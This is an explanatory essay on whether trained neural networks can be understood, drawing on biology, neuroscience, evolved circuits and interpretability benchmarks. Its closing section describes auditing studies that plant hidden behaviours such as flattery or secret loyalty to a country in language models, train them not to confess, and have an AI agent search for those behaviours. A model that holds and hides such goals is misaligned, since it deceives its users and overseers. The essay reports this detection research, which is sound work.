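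A genome is closer to a recipe for growing a body than to a description of the result, so a model 93 times the size of the human genome doesn't necessarily need an explanation 93 times as long as an explanation of a person. The genome's nearest counterpart in a model is the short training code. The weights are more like the connections in an adult brain, which number over 100 trillion according to *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020). Even at one byte per connection, that makes 100,000 gigabytes, more than 1,400 times the size of the model. So whether the model or the organism is bigger depends on which part of the organism we count.

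A system's size in bytes is a poor guide to how long an explanation of it would be. The genome is fairly short, yet nobody can tell from it how a body works. Lillicrap and Kording report that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, these would take up no more space than a 33,000-word text, which a person could read in an afternoon. But the compressed networks were not understandable in any meaningful sense. File size limits how much information training can have stored in the model, but an explanation could be far shorter than the file if much of its content is redundant, or longer if every number needs a sentence of commentary.

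### Fitting the data without learning a rule

Hasson and colleagues, who are neuroscientists, doubt that the weights contain a neat explanation. They argue that brains and artificial networks both adjust enormous numbers of connections until they fit a rich sample of the world. A network then handles a new case by its closeness to familiar ones, without having learned any rule that generated them. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which adapts a fish to water without using any theory of hydrodynamics.

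They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a slightly noisy sine wave, with x between −5 and 5, then tested it on new points between −15 and 15. Within the training range, the network predicted as well as the sine formula, which has one adjustable number in their set-up. Outside that range, it predicted poorly. They then retrained it on 30,000 points that followed the sine wave in the middle and wandered at random on either side. The network now predicted new points well across the whole range, where the formula would have failed.

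On this view, someone who opened the first network and found something like a sine wave inside would have found a property of the training data. The network's failure beyond 5 shows that it does not apply the rule. Hasson and colleagues liken the search for elegant principles inside networks to pre-Darwinian explanations of animals. They prefer to explain a network by its architecture, learning rule, objective and training data, and in these terms they consider it a "glass box". Such an explanation can help predict failures without examining individual neurons. For instance, they expect a face-recognition network trained only on Western faces to do badly on East Asian ones.

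If direct fit described everything that models do, much of mechanistic interpretability would be a search for rules that aren't there. The training recipe and data would be the global explanation of a model, and researchers could say little about why it gave a particular answer. But the sine experiment used one small network and a narrow range of data, so it doesn't settle whether other networks learn rules. Researchers can investigate that by studying those networks.

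Some of the evidence since 2020 goes against the strong version of the thesis. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas as an intermediate step to "Austin", but also uses a shortcut that skips this step. One answer can therefore involve both something like reasoning and something like direct fit. Hasson and colleagues also wrote that artificial networks "fail miserably" at generalising across contexts, a judgement that has not held up well. Better performance doesn't refute them, though, because they also argued that with broad enough data, fitting would come to look like knowing the rule, so researchers have to look inside a model to tell the two apart.

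### Levels that engineers put there

Marr used a cash register to explain his three levels, and the philosopher Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, thinks it is no accident that he chose a machine. The levels allow a scientist to study the procedure a system follows without first studying what the system is made of. As Daniel Dennett had observed, they match the stages in which engineers design a machine. Engineers decide what it should do, work out a method and then build it. A cash register has distinct levels because its makers designed it that way, but neuroscientists who expect to find such levels in a brain are relying on an analogy.

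The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon offered a reason to think the analogy holds. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, and each time the watchmaker adds one there is a 1% chance that an interruption makes the unfinished work fall apart. The chance of finishing the watch in one go is about 1 in 23,000. A watchmaker who assembles stable units of ten parts will complete each unit about 90% of the time, and loses at most a few minutes' work when interrupted. Simon concluded that evolution, too, could have produced complicated organisms only through stable intermediate forms, and that organisms should therefore consist of fairly independent units that scientists can study separately.

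Chirimuuta replies that evolution is much less tidy than a watchmaker. It reuses parts that served one function for another, so influences run between levels and in all directions within them. Biologists long thought that the brain's many glial cells merely supported the neurons, but they now appear to contribute to cognition as well. It is often unclear which parts of a brain process information and which only hold it together, whereas in a computer these parts are separate.

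A trained model is more like a machine than an organism in one important way. Its weights give practically the same results on different chips, and none of its neurons has to keep the others alive, so researchers can ignore the hardware. Neuroscientists can't safely do that. But nobody designed the procedure by which the model's weights turn an input into an output.

Recent work on small networks suggests that a network may not have a unique description at this level. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks that had learned simple logic gates, such as "one or the other, but not both". A network could compute this gate by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or by checking whether only the left input is on or only the right one is. The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced a gate perfectly, and then for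 interpretations that fitted each circuit. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both searches found many answers that fitted equally well, and the number of possible interpretations of a circuit grows exponentially with its size. Even with complete access to a network, researchers may therefore be left with several algorithms and no way to choose between them, unless they adopt a stricter standard for what counts as the right one.

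Researchers therefore risk finding the levels they assumed beforehand. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, everyone who had found a circuit in a real language model had first had to specify the full algorithm they were looking for. It also questions the assumption that each of the smallest parts performs exactly one operation. Newer methods depend less on the researcher's guess. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, but found that it prepared candidate words before starting the line.

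Chirimuuta also warns that modern networks are not necessarily good models of organisms just because they are much less orderly than older machines. Comparing a brain with a machine was helpful because people understood the machine. A trained network may be more like a brain than a cash register is, but it is less useful for explaining one. While we know so little about how networks work, we may also overlook ways they differ from living things.

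## What biology has explained in systems nobody designed

Comparing learned models to organisms lowers expectations of interpretability only if organisms have proved too hard to understand. Many people assume that they have. Wentworth (2019), in *Book Review*, recalls a talk by a synthetic biologist who had used a genetic algorithm to evolve an electronic circuit. Such an algorithm randomly changes a population of designs and keeps the ones that perform best. The biologist printed out the winning circuit and asked an electrical engineering colleague to work out what it did. The colleague refused, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans."

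The biologist thought the same was true of organisms, that researchers could take them apart, list the pieces and simulate the whole, but had no reason to expect any deeper understanding. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, used to agree and said the same of neural networks. He changed his mind over the next few years, largely because of Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, which argues that evolution tinkers at random but keeps arriving at the same small set of circuit elements. The engineer in the story never tried to analyse the circuit, so the story doesn't show that it couldn't be understood. Alon's book describes cases in which people did try to analyse biological circuits.

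### Wiring patterns that are rare in random networks

The bacterium *E. coli* can make about 4,500 proteins, but it needs different ones at different times. It makes the proteins for digesting lactose only when it has plenty of lactose and little glucose. About 300 of its proteins are transcription factors, which respond to conditions such as starvation or damaged DNA by switching genes on or off. Some of those genes make other transcription factors, so the genes form a network. Each node is a gene, or a group of genes that the cell reads together, and each link runs from a transcription factor's gene to a gene it controls.

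Mutations can easily link almost any transcription factor to any gene. If mutation alone had shaped the network of these links, it should look random. Alon checks this by looking for motifs, patterns that occur far more often in the real network than in random networks of the same size. The simplest is the self-loop, in which a transcription factor controls its own gene.

The *E. coli* network in Alon's book has 424 nodes and 519 links. The course notes *Lecture 17* show how many self-loops, or links from a node back to itself, to expect by chance. If each link leads to a random node, it has a 1 in 424 chance of being a self-loop, so 519 links should produce about 1.2 self-loops on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 across random networks. The real network has 40, about 35 standard deviations more than expected by chance.

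In a feed-forward loop, gene X controls gene Y, and X and Y both control gene Z. *Lecture 20*, from the same course, estimates how many of these loops to expect if links were placed at random. There are about 424³ ways to pick X, Y and Z in order. Each of the three links exists with a probability of 519/424², because 519 links are spread over 424² possible pairs. Multiplying the number of ways by the probability of all three links gives (519/424)³, or about 1.7 if we first round the ratio to 1.2. The real network has 42 feed-forward loops.

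Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) point out in *Network motifs* that these comparisons depend on what counts as random. The simple calculation lets any gene control any other, but in *E. coli* only transcription factors control genes, and a few of them control a great many. Suppose two transcription factors each control 100 of the 424 genes, chosen at random, and one also controls the other. They will share about 24 targets (100 × 100/424), and each shared target completes a feed-forward loop. So a few well-connected regulators could produce dozens of loops even if natural selection had never favoured the pattern.

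Alon's group had partly allowed for this by also comparing *E. coli* with 1,000 shuffled networks in which every node kept its own number of incoming and outgoing links. The real network still had significantly more feed-forward loops. Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, found that a neutral model, in which selection favours no pattern, produces many of them, because transcription factors with many targets often share some. The comparison of 42 with 1.7 therefore exaggerates how much selection must have done, though Camas and Poyatos still thought that a substantial group of structures looked adaptive. Self-loops are less open to this objection, since a randomly placed link has the same 1 in 424 chance of returning to its own gene however many other links the gene has.

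Wentworth also treats the near-absence of longer feedback loops in bacteria as a sign of order. This is weak evidence, because more than 80% of the shuffled networks had no such loops.

For understanding the network, why a pattern recurs matters less than whether recognising it helps explain what the genes do.

### What the patterns do for a cell

In most of *E. coli*'s self-loops, the protein represses its own gene, which can make the gene respond faster. Suppose a cell gets rid of a protein only by growing and dividing every 20 minutes. Without a self-loop, the protein takes 20 minutes to reach half its final level. With strong self-repression, the gene can produce the protein quickly at first and slow down as it accumulates. In the simplest case, the formula in *Lecture 17* gives a time of about four minutes to reach half the final level.

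The notes warn that a common pattern need not be important, but they argue that self-loops are. One *E. coli* cell can multiply to about 100 billion in 12 hours. Copying errors change any given letter of DNA about once in a billion copies, so roughly 100 of those cells will have a change at any particular letter. The notes conclude that useless self-loops would disappear within days. That seems much too fast, because 100 mutants among 100 billion cells remain a tiny minority unless they grow faster than the rest. Over millions of years, though, 40 useless loops seem unlikely to survive a steady supply of mutations that break them.

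A feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose protein X starts production of protein Y, and gene Z needs both proteins to switch on. When a signal activates X, Y has to build up to a threshold before Z switches on. If the threshold is half of Y's final level and takes 20 minutes to reach, a five-minute signal has no effect on Z, because Y reaches only about 16% of its final level. When X switches off, Z switches off at once. If X or Y alone is enough to activate Z, the delay comes when the signal ends instead. Alon's group has measured the delayed start in living *E. coli*, in the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose.

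Each of the three links can either activate or repress its target, so there are eight types of feed-forward loop. Two of these types account for 80% of the loops in the *E. coli* network. Networks of proteins and of neurons have many of the same motifs. The networks that control how animals develop have another, in which two genes form a positive feedback loop. This gives a cell a kind of memory, so one that is becoming a liver cell doesn't turn into a kidney cell halfway.

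But a wiring diagram doesn't determine what a circuit does. Ingram and colleagues modelled the bi-fan, in which two regulators both control the same two genes, and found that it could behave in many ways depending on the strengths and speeds of the reactions. Motifs can also behave differently when combined. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026) describes work by Adler and colleagues on feed-forward loops with self-loops added. In one type of feed-forward loop, the output normally rises briefly and falls again. With a self-loop on the middle gene, the output still did this if the input started high, but if the input started low, it rose late and stayed high. The middle genes of *E. coli*'s feed-forward loops often have self-loops, so a biologist who understood each motif separately could predict the wrong behaviour for the two together.

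### A reaction that looks like waste

Some of biology's best explanations show what seemingly pointless chemical reactions are for. A ribosome, which builds proteins in a cell, reads genetic instructions three letters at a time and must match each triplet to a carrier molecule with the right amino acid. Wrong carriers also stick to the ribosome, but they fall off sooner. If they fall off 100 times as fast, about 1 in 100 of the carriers attached at any moment will be wrong. At that error rate, only about 5% of proteins with 300 amino acids would have no errors.

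Cells do much better by means of kinetic proofreading, which John Hopfield described in 1974. The numbers in this example are for many ribosomes together:

1. Carriers attach and fall off until, say, a million right ones and 10,000 wrong ones are attached. The error rate is 1 in 100.
2. A reaction that uses energy, and so hardly ever runs backwards, changes the attached carriers into a second state.
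3. There is a delay before the ribosome uses the amino acid. Carriers that fall off during the delay have to start again from the beginning. If one in ten right carriers stays on, but only one in 1,000 wrong ones, 100,000 right carriers and 10 wrong ones are left.
4. The ribosome adds the amino acids from these carriers to the protein. The error rate is now 1 in 10,000, and about 97% of proteins with 300 amino acids come out flawless.

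The delay gives wrong carriers a second chance to fall off. The energy keeps the reaction in step 2 running mostly forwards. If it ran backwards as easily, carriers could also enter the second state directly, and the error rate would return to 1 in 100. A cell can repeat the step to reduce errors further. The immune system uses the same method to recognise its targets.

On its own, the reaction seems only to use up energy, slow protein production and, in this example, throw away nine out of ten correct carriers. It makes sense once we know that the cell needs more accuracy than binding alone can provide. Wentworth takes this as a warning against concluding that a system is arbitrary because it looks arbitrary.

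### Why only a few designs work

When we walk from a dark room into sunlight, our eyes respond strongly and then adjust. Bacteria searching for food adjust in a similar way, detecting changes in concentration against background levels that vary a thousandfold. Biologists call this exact adaptation if the output returns to precisely its original baseline after the input settles at a new level.

The standard engineering method for this is integral feedback, which cells also use. The system has a store that grows when the output is above its target and shrinks when it is below. Suppose the output equals the input minus the store, and the target is 1. With an input of 5 and a store of 4, the output is 1. If the input jumps to 8, the output jumps to 4 and the store starts to grow. As it grows, the output falls, and the store stops growing only when it reaches 7 and the output is back at 1. If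 a cell has 20% less of the protein that fills the store, the output takes longer to return but still ends up at 1.

Simpler designs can also adapt, but they are fragile. A circuit could have a slower second branch that subtracts a copy of the input, so that any increase eventually cancels out. But if the copy is 20% too weak, a rise of 3 in the input leaves the output permanently 0.6 too high. Protein levels in cells vary by chance, so a cell could not rely on this circuit.

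The same principle explains how the body keeps blood glucose near 5 millimoles per litre. The store is the number of insulin-producing beta cells in the pancreas. When glucose is too high, beta cells slowly multiply, insulin rises and other tissues use more glucose. When it is too low, some beta cells die. A mutant beta cell that registers more glucose than is present could multiply and take over. Beta cells protect against this by dying when they detect very high glucose. But if glucose really is very high, this protection kills healthy beta cells, which reduces insulin and raises glucose further. Alon connects this runaway process to type 2 diabetes, so the explanation covers both how the system normally works and a way it fails.

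Wentworth concludes from these cases that very few designs can do such jobs reliably, and that people can understand the ones that do. In another example, many receptors that pass a signal into a cell both activate and deactivate a molecule inside it. Having more receptors speeds up both reactions equally, so it changes how quickly the signal settles but not its final level. If the receptors only activated the molecule, a cell with 20% more of them would register a stronger signal. Wentworth also describes a brute-force search for chemical systems that could reliably lay out an animal's body pattern. Only a few small regions of the search space worked, and all used a similar mechanism.

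This is the most useful part of biology's record for explaining learned models, because it gives a reason to expect understandable structure where nobody has looked yet. But it may apply less strongly to models. A cell has to work even though the amounts of its parts vary, whereas a model's weights stay fixed after training, so a model can depend on a delicate cancellation that would fail in a cell. Still, a useful model has to handle inputs it has never seen, which probably rules out many designs too. The biological argument also starts from a precise statement of the job, such as returning glucose to 5 millimoles per litre. Nobody can state so exactly what a language model has to do to hold a conversation, and without such a statement it is hard to show that only a few designs would work.

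### What textbooks leave out

An author explaining biology's design principles will naturally choose mechanisms that are already understood, so a book full of clear examples could exist even if most of biology were impossible to understand. The examples may also be too simple to help much with what people most want to understand. Knowing how a bacterium switches on its sugar genes does little to explain how John von Neumann's brain produced new mathematics.

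There may be a similar bias within each example. Alon's group assembled its network from links that other biologists had already established. Complicated links are harder to detect than simple ones, so the known part of the network may be tidier than the rest. The group found that the network's main motifs were still highly significant after it removed or rearranged a quarter of the links at random. This suggests that random mistakes don't explain the result, but most of the missing links could still be complicated ones.

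Wentworth accepts that there is a natural objection to the choice of examples, but replies that some systems will remain unexplained until biologists have explained everything, so being unexplained today doesn't show that a system is opaque. He agrees that opaque systems exist, and gives pseudorandom number generators as a likely example. But he argues that people can prove a system is understandable by understanding it, while a failure to understand it is never proof of opacity and counts as evidence only to a degree that depends on who tried, how hard they tried and what incentives they had. He adds that he has called many systems in several fields hopelessly opaque, and that he later turned out to be wrong about most of them.

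His own record is less persuasive than it sounds, because he could discover he was wrong only about systems that someone later understood. The point about effort is more persuasive, and it suggests looking at how far people have got with organisms that many capable researchers have tried to understand completely.

### The minimal cell and the worm

*E. coli* is one of the most thoroughly studied organisms, yet in 2019 Ghatak and colleagues reported that about 35% of its genes still lacked experimental evidence of what they do. Some of these genes may matter only in conditions that laboratories seldom reproduce, so a simpler cell is a fairer test of how much biology has explained.

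In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute created JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterial cell stripped of nearly every gene it could do without in the laboratory. It had 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that could grow on its own in a laboratory culture. The researchers could not say what 149 of these genes, nearly a third, specifically did. Switching genes off had shown that the cell needed them to live or to grow at a reasonable speed, but not why. Similarly, researchers who ablate part of a learned model often find that the model needs that part without learning what it does.

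The gap has since narrowed. A later version, JCVI-syn3A, has 452 protein-coding genes, and by 2022 about 90 of them, or a fifth, still had no clear function. That year researchers published a detailed simulation of the cell's metabolism and gene activity that reproduced some of its measured behaviour. They could predict part of what the cell does before anyone knew what all its genes were for. But biologists still can't explain the cell as a whole, even though they stripped it down partly to make it easier to understand.

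The roundworm *C. elegans* provides a similar test for nervous systems. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons, traced through thousands of electron microscope images. The diagram includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Biologists have used it to explain some behaviours quite well. For example, they killed individual neurons with a laser to work out which ones make the worm back away from a touch on the head. But 40 years later, nobody can derive the worm's behaviour as a whole from the diagram.

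One reason is that the diagram, like the brain maps Olah describes, doesn't show what effect each connection has. It also leaves out chemical signals that travel between neurons not joined by a synapse. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because some signals bypassed the synapses.

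Neither problem arises in a learned model, where researchers have every weight and no signal can travel outside the connections in the code. So the worm is weak evidence that people can't understand a network they can measure completely. But Lillicrap and Kording's image-recognition networks remain unexplained even with this access. Better measurements might therefore still leave the worm unexplained if biologists lack a method for turning them into an explanation.

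## Biologists' methods tried on systems whose workings are known

When biologists can't explain how a worm behaves, it is hard to tell whether they need better data or better methods. One way to find out is to try the same methods on something people already understand. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, did this as a thought experiment with a broken transistor radio. He studied how cells kill themselves, a subject on which biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year while remaining nearly as confused as before.

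The biologists in Lazebnik's story know only that a radio is supposed to play music. They obtain a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and start removing them one at a time. Removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to an extendable metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds radios that play without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part a radio needs. Readers who know radios will probably recognise two aerials and a waveband switch. The biologists have correctly established when each part is necessary, but they do not know what an aerial does.

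The biologists' catalogue of the radio's parts is enough to replace a burnt part, which is black and smells. It doesn't help when several tunable parts are out of adjustment, because these look normal and are connected correctly. Lazebnik thought a repairman could fix the radio because engineers have a formal language. A circuit diagram gives the value of every component, so an engineer can calculate what the circuit will do and can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. Biologists, he complained, put their favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows.

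Only part of this complaint applies to learned models. The weights are already an exact, quantitative description of the model, but researchers lack a list of standard modules to look for. Features, circuits and Alon's motifs are all attempts to provide one. An engineer expects to find amplifiers in a radio because engineers build radios out of them, but nobody knows in advance what training will produce.

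### Neuroscience on a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the thought experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each.

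The researchers had everything neuroscientists wish for, including a complete wiring diagram, noise-free recordings and the ability to disable any part. They also knew what a good answer would look like. Electrical engineering students learn that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for instance) and stores the result. They also learn that transistors make up logic gates, and that gates make up the circuit that adds.

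Jonas and Kording tested what each transistor was for by jamming them one at a time in the "on" position and checking whether the console still drew the first frame of each game. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one for 186. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, and the transistors only carry out simple steps, such as carrying a 1 from one column of a sum to the next. If Donkey Kong needs a particular carry while it starts up and the other games don't, the transistor that performs it will look specific to Donkey Kong, though the pattern would probably not hold if a fourth game were tested. A neuroscientist with similar results from an animal might conclude that a cell was dedicated to one behavior.

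Neuroscientists also plot what a neuron responds to as a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness. The researchers knew that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting pixel brightness, and suspected that the curves reflected different stages of the game. For example, if the chip did more arithmetic while drawing a bright score, every transistor in the adder would seem tuned to bright pixels.

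Their other analyses also gave results that looked like neuroscience:

- An algorithm that sorted part of the chip's transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the groups did match real functions, such as holding data between steps.
- Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet larger groups were strongly coordinated. Neurons show the same pattern, which people often take as a clue to how they interact. In the chip, it came from very simple interactions.
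- Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain. They were by-products of the computation.
- A method called Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future. It correctly found that the registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.
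- The researchers summarised the activity of all the transistors as six components, a number they chose by hand because it was the easiest to interpret. Some components followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them doesn't tell anyone how the chip adds.

Most of these results are true of the chip but suggest a false or empty explanation. More data of the same kind would not have corrected those explanations, since the simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes per second. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They thought lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. They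 also thought better theories would help, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

### Replies from neuroscience

The study divided neuroscientists when Jonas presented it at a workshop, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, and some people there told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already told a similar story, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with faulty displays and finds that all of them have damaged video cards. Repeating this for other faults shows which regions are necessary for which functions, but it doesn't explain how a computer works.

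Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, agreed that the methods had failed, but blamed the study for examining the chip before the behaviour it produced. They argued that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing is not behaviour, and that the study tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the console would first study the game, including the positions and colours of the figures, the scoring and the response to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produced them. Jonas and Kording had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that their simulation was too slow to play for long and that nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. But Krakauer and colleagues thought that even a complete recording of a game with a player would have been useless without a hypothesis.

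Their best example of the alternative is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to do this using the difference in arrival time between the ears. Suppose a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds before the left. If the signal from the right ear takes a path that is 100 microseconds slower, both signals arrive together at a neuron that fires only when its inputs coincide. A row of such neurons, each with a different delay, converts a time difference into a position along the row. Biologists who knew what to look for later found largely this arrangement in the owl, but they also found that gerbils solve the same problem by a different method. So studying behaviour can tell researchers what a brain has to compute, but they have to look inside to find out how.

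This reply is convincing about brains but harder to apply to language models, whose job nobody can state as precisely as locating a sound.

Another reason the microprocessor is an imperfect stand-in for a learned model is that the games it runs are separate from the chip, whereas a trained network's abilities are in its weights. Disabling part of a network therefore removes some of what it has learned, which may be more informative than disabling a transistor. But parts of a network can also serve many tasks at once, as an adder does, and disabling those parts would mislead researchers in the same way.

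### A circuit that evolved on a chip

Unlike the engineer in Wentworth's story, who refused to examine an evolved circuit, researchers in a well-known case from the 1990s examined one and made considerable progress in understanding it. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip. Each cell performs a simple logical operation and passes signals to its neighbours, and 1,800 bits specify the whole configuration. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

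Thompson gave the circuit no clock. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, or a million nanoseconds, and a cell responds in under five nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure time with parts that were about 200,000 times too fast. The algorithm began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next 50 mostly from the better ones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the job without visible error.

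Thompson then used a form of ablation, holding the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without affecting performance. This left 32 cells that mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit even though its own output was not connected to anything. When Thompson loaded the same configuration onto another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Warming the chip with a 60-watt bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows, changed which frequencies the circuit could distinguish.

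Researchers later explained much of this, by a combination of recording, simulation and comparison with the circuit's evolutionary ancestors:

1. When the input goes high, every loop in the circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and no activity is detectable until the input falls.
2. When the input falls, one group of cells starts to oscillate. How it does so in the first 100 nanoseconds depends on how long the input was high.
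3. The other cells convert this difference into a steady output within about 200 nanoseconds.
4. The timing of the signals between these groups is critical. The seemingly unconnected cells lie on or right beside the signals' paths and affect the delays.

Nobody found out how the circuit keeps a trace of the pulse's length while it has no activity. Researchers ruled out circulating signals and heat, and guessed that electric charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the silicon. Neither their simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. Because every cycle returns the circuit to the same fixed state, they could still conclude that it is very unlikely to start misbehaving after weeks of normal use, which matters to engineers.

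This is a better result for the biological approach than the microprocessor study. Like Jonas and Kording, the researchers used ablation and recording, but they used them to choose between specific explanations of one odd behaviour, and they checked those explanations in simulation. They also had only 32 cells to study. What remains unexplained is in the physics of the chip, which researchers can ignore when they study a learned model.

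### Transformers with a known program inside

Researchers can't check their explanations of most learned models against a known answer, so they have built some models whose workings they already know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP block first writes a 1 for each "x" and a 0 for every other letter. An attention block then averages these numbers up to the current letter. Another program sorts numbers. For each number, it counts how many are no larger, which gives the number's place in the order, and then moves it there.

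Lindner and colleagues proposed compiled models as a test bed for interpretability methods because researchers can check whether a method's account is faithful to the known program. They warn that these models are not necessarily realistic. The compiler gives each variable its own space in the residual stream, which makes variables much easier to find than in a model where they overlap. To get closer to real models, they used gradient descent to compress compiled transformers into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary information and stored less important features in superposition.

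Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated a large set of programs with their compiled weights and trained a model to recover each program from its weights. On new examples, the model reproduced the program exactly more than 30% of the time, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the original.

In roughly four cases out of ten, the recovered program gave the right answers but was not the one that went into the compiler. Some of these programs may differ only trivially from the original, and others may describe a method the model doesn't use, like a cashier's assumption that an electronic register adds in decimal. Even so, the decompiler succeeded at explaining whole models, which suggests that weights can sometimes be translated into a readable program. But Thurnherr and Riesen credit the simple form of the compiled weights,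 and their decompiler learned from thousands of solved examples. Nobody has a comparable set of correct programs for models that got their weights from training.

### Sparse autoencoders with known or random features

Researchers can also check a sparse autoencoder by giving it data made from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made 3,200 random feature directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. They added together about 20 active features at a time to produce artificial activity, then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on it, each with a dictionary of exactly the right size.

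In the more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of samples and others only once in several hundred thousand. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a reasonable result. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. They mainly recovered the most common features. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can reproduce much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features. Reproducing the data well is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features behind a rare but dangerous behaviour.

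When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered three out of 3,200. So the method can work under some conditions, but we can't tell from the usual score when it has. The test was made easier by using data that consisted of a few features in superposition, which may not be true of a real model. It may also have been made harder by having 32 features per dimension, which is very crowded.

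For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which one part was fixed at random instead of learned. In some versions this was the directions, and in others it was the rules for which inputs activate a feature. These versions did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 to the ordinary ones' 0.90 for how well descriptions matched the features, and 0.73 to 0.72 for making precise changes to what the model did.

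One of the handicaps still allowed a good deal of learning. It let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which is a substantial change in a space so large that two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The comparison therefore shows that these tests can't distinguish good dictionaries from much worse ones, not that the features of ordinary autoencoders are random.

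In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models. A language model then described each feature and judged, from the description, whether the right words were marked in a passage. Features from the random models often scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in larger models, even though a random model can't predict text.

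The descriptions were accurate. Each time the word "cat" occurs, it enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers don't entirely scramble them. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "cat". When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, scores fell almost to chance.

Trained models did differ from random ones in one way. In their later layers, features tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders extract far more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. So some features of trained models do come from learning, but an average score for how well features are described isn't evidence of that. Alon's group likewise compared *E.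 coli*'s network with shuffled networks to see which patterns would appear by chance.

### Searching for planted behaviour

An auditing game is closer to the way safety researchers might use these methods. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which teams searched for a planted goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used several techniques from that game in a larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

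The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

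| Extra tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
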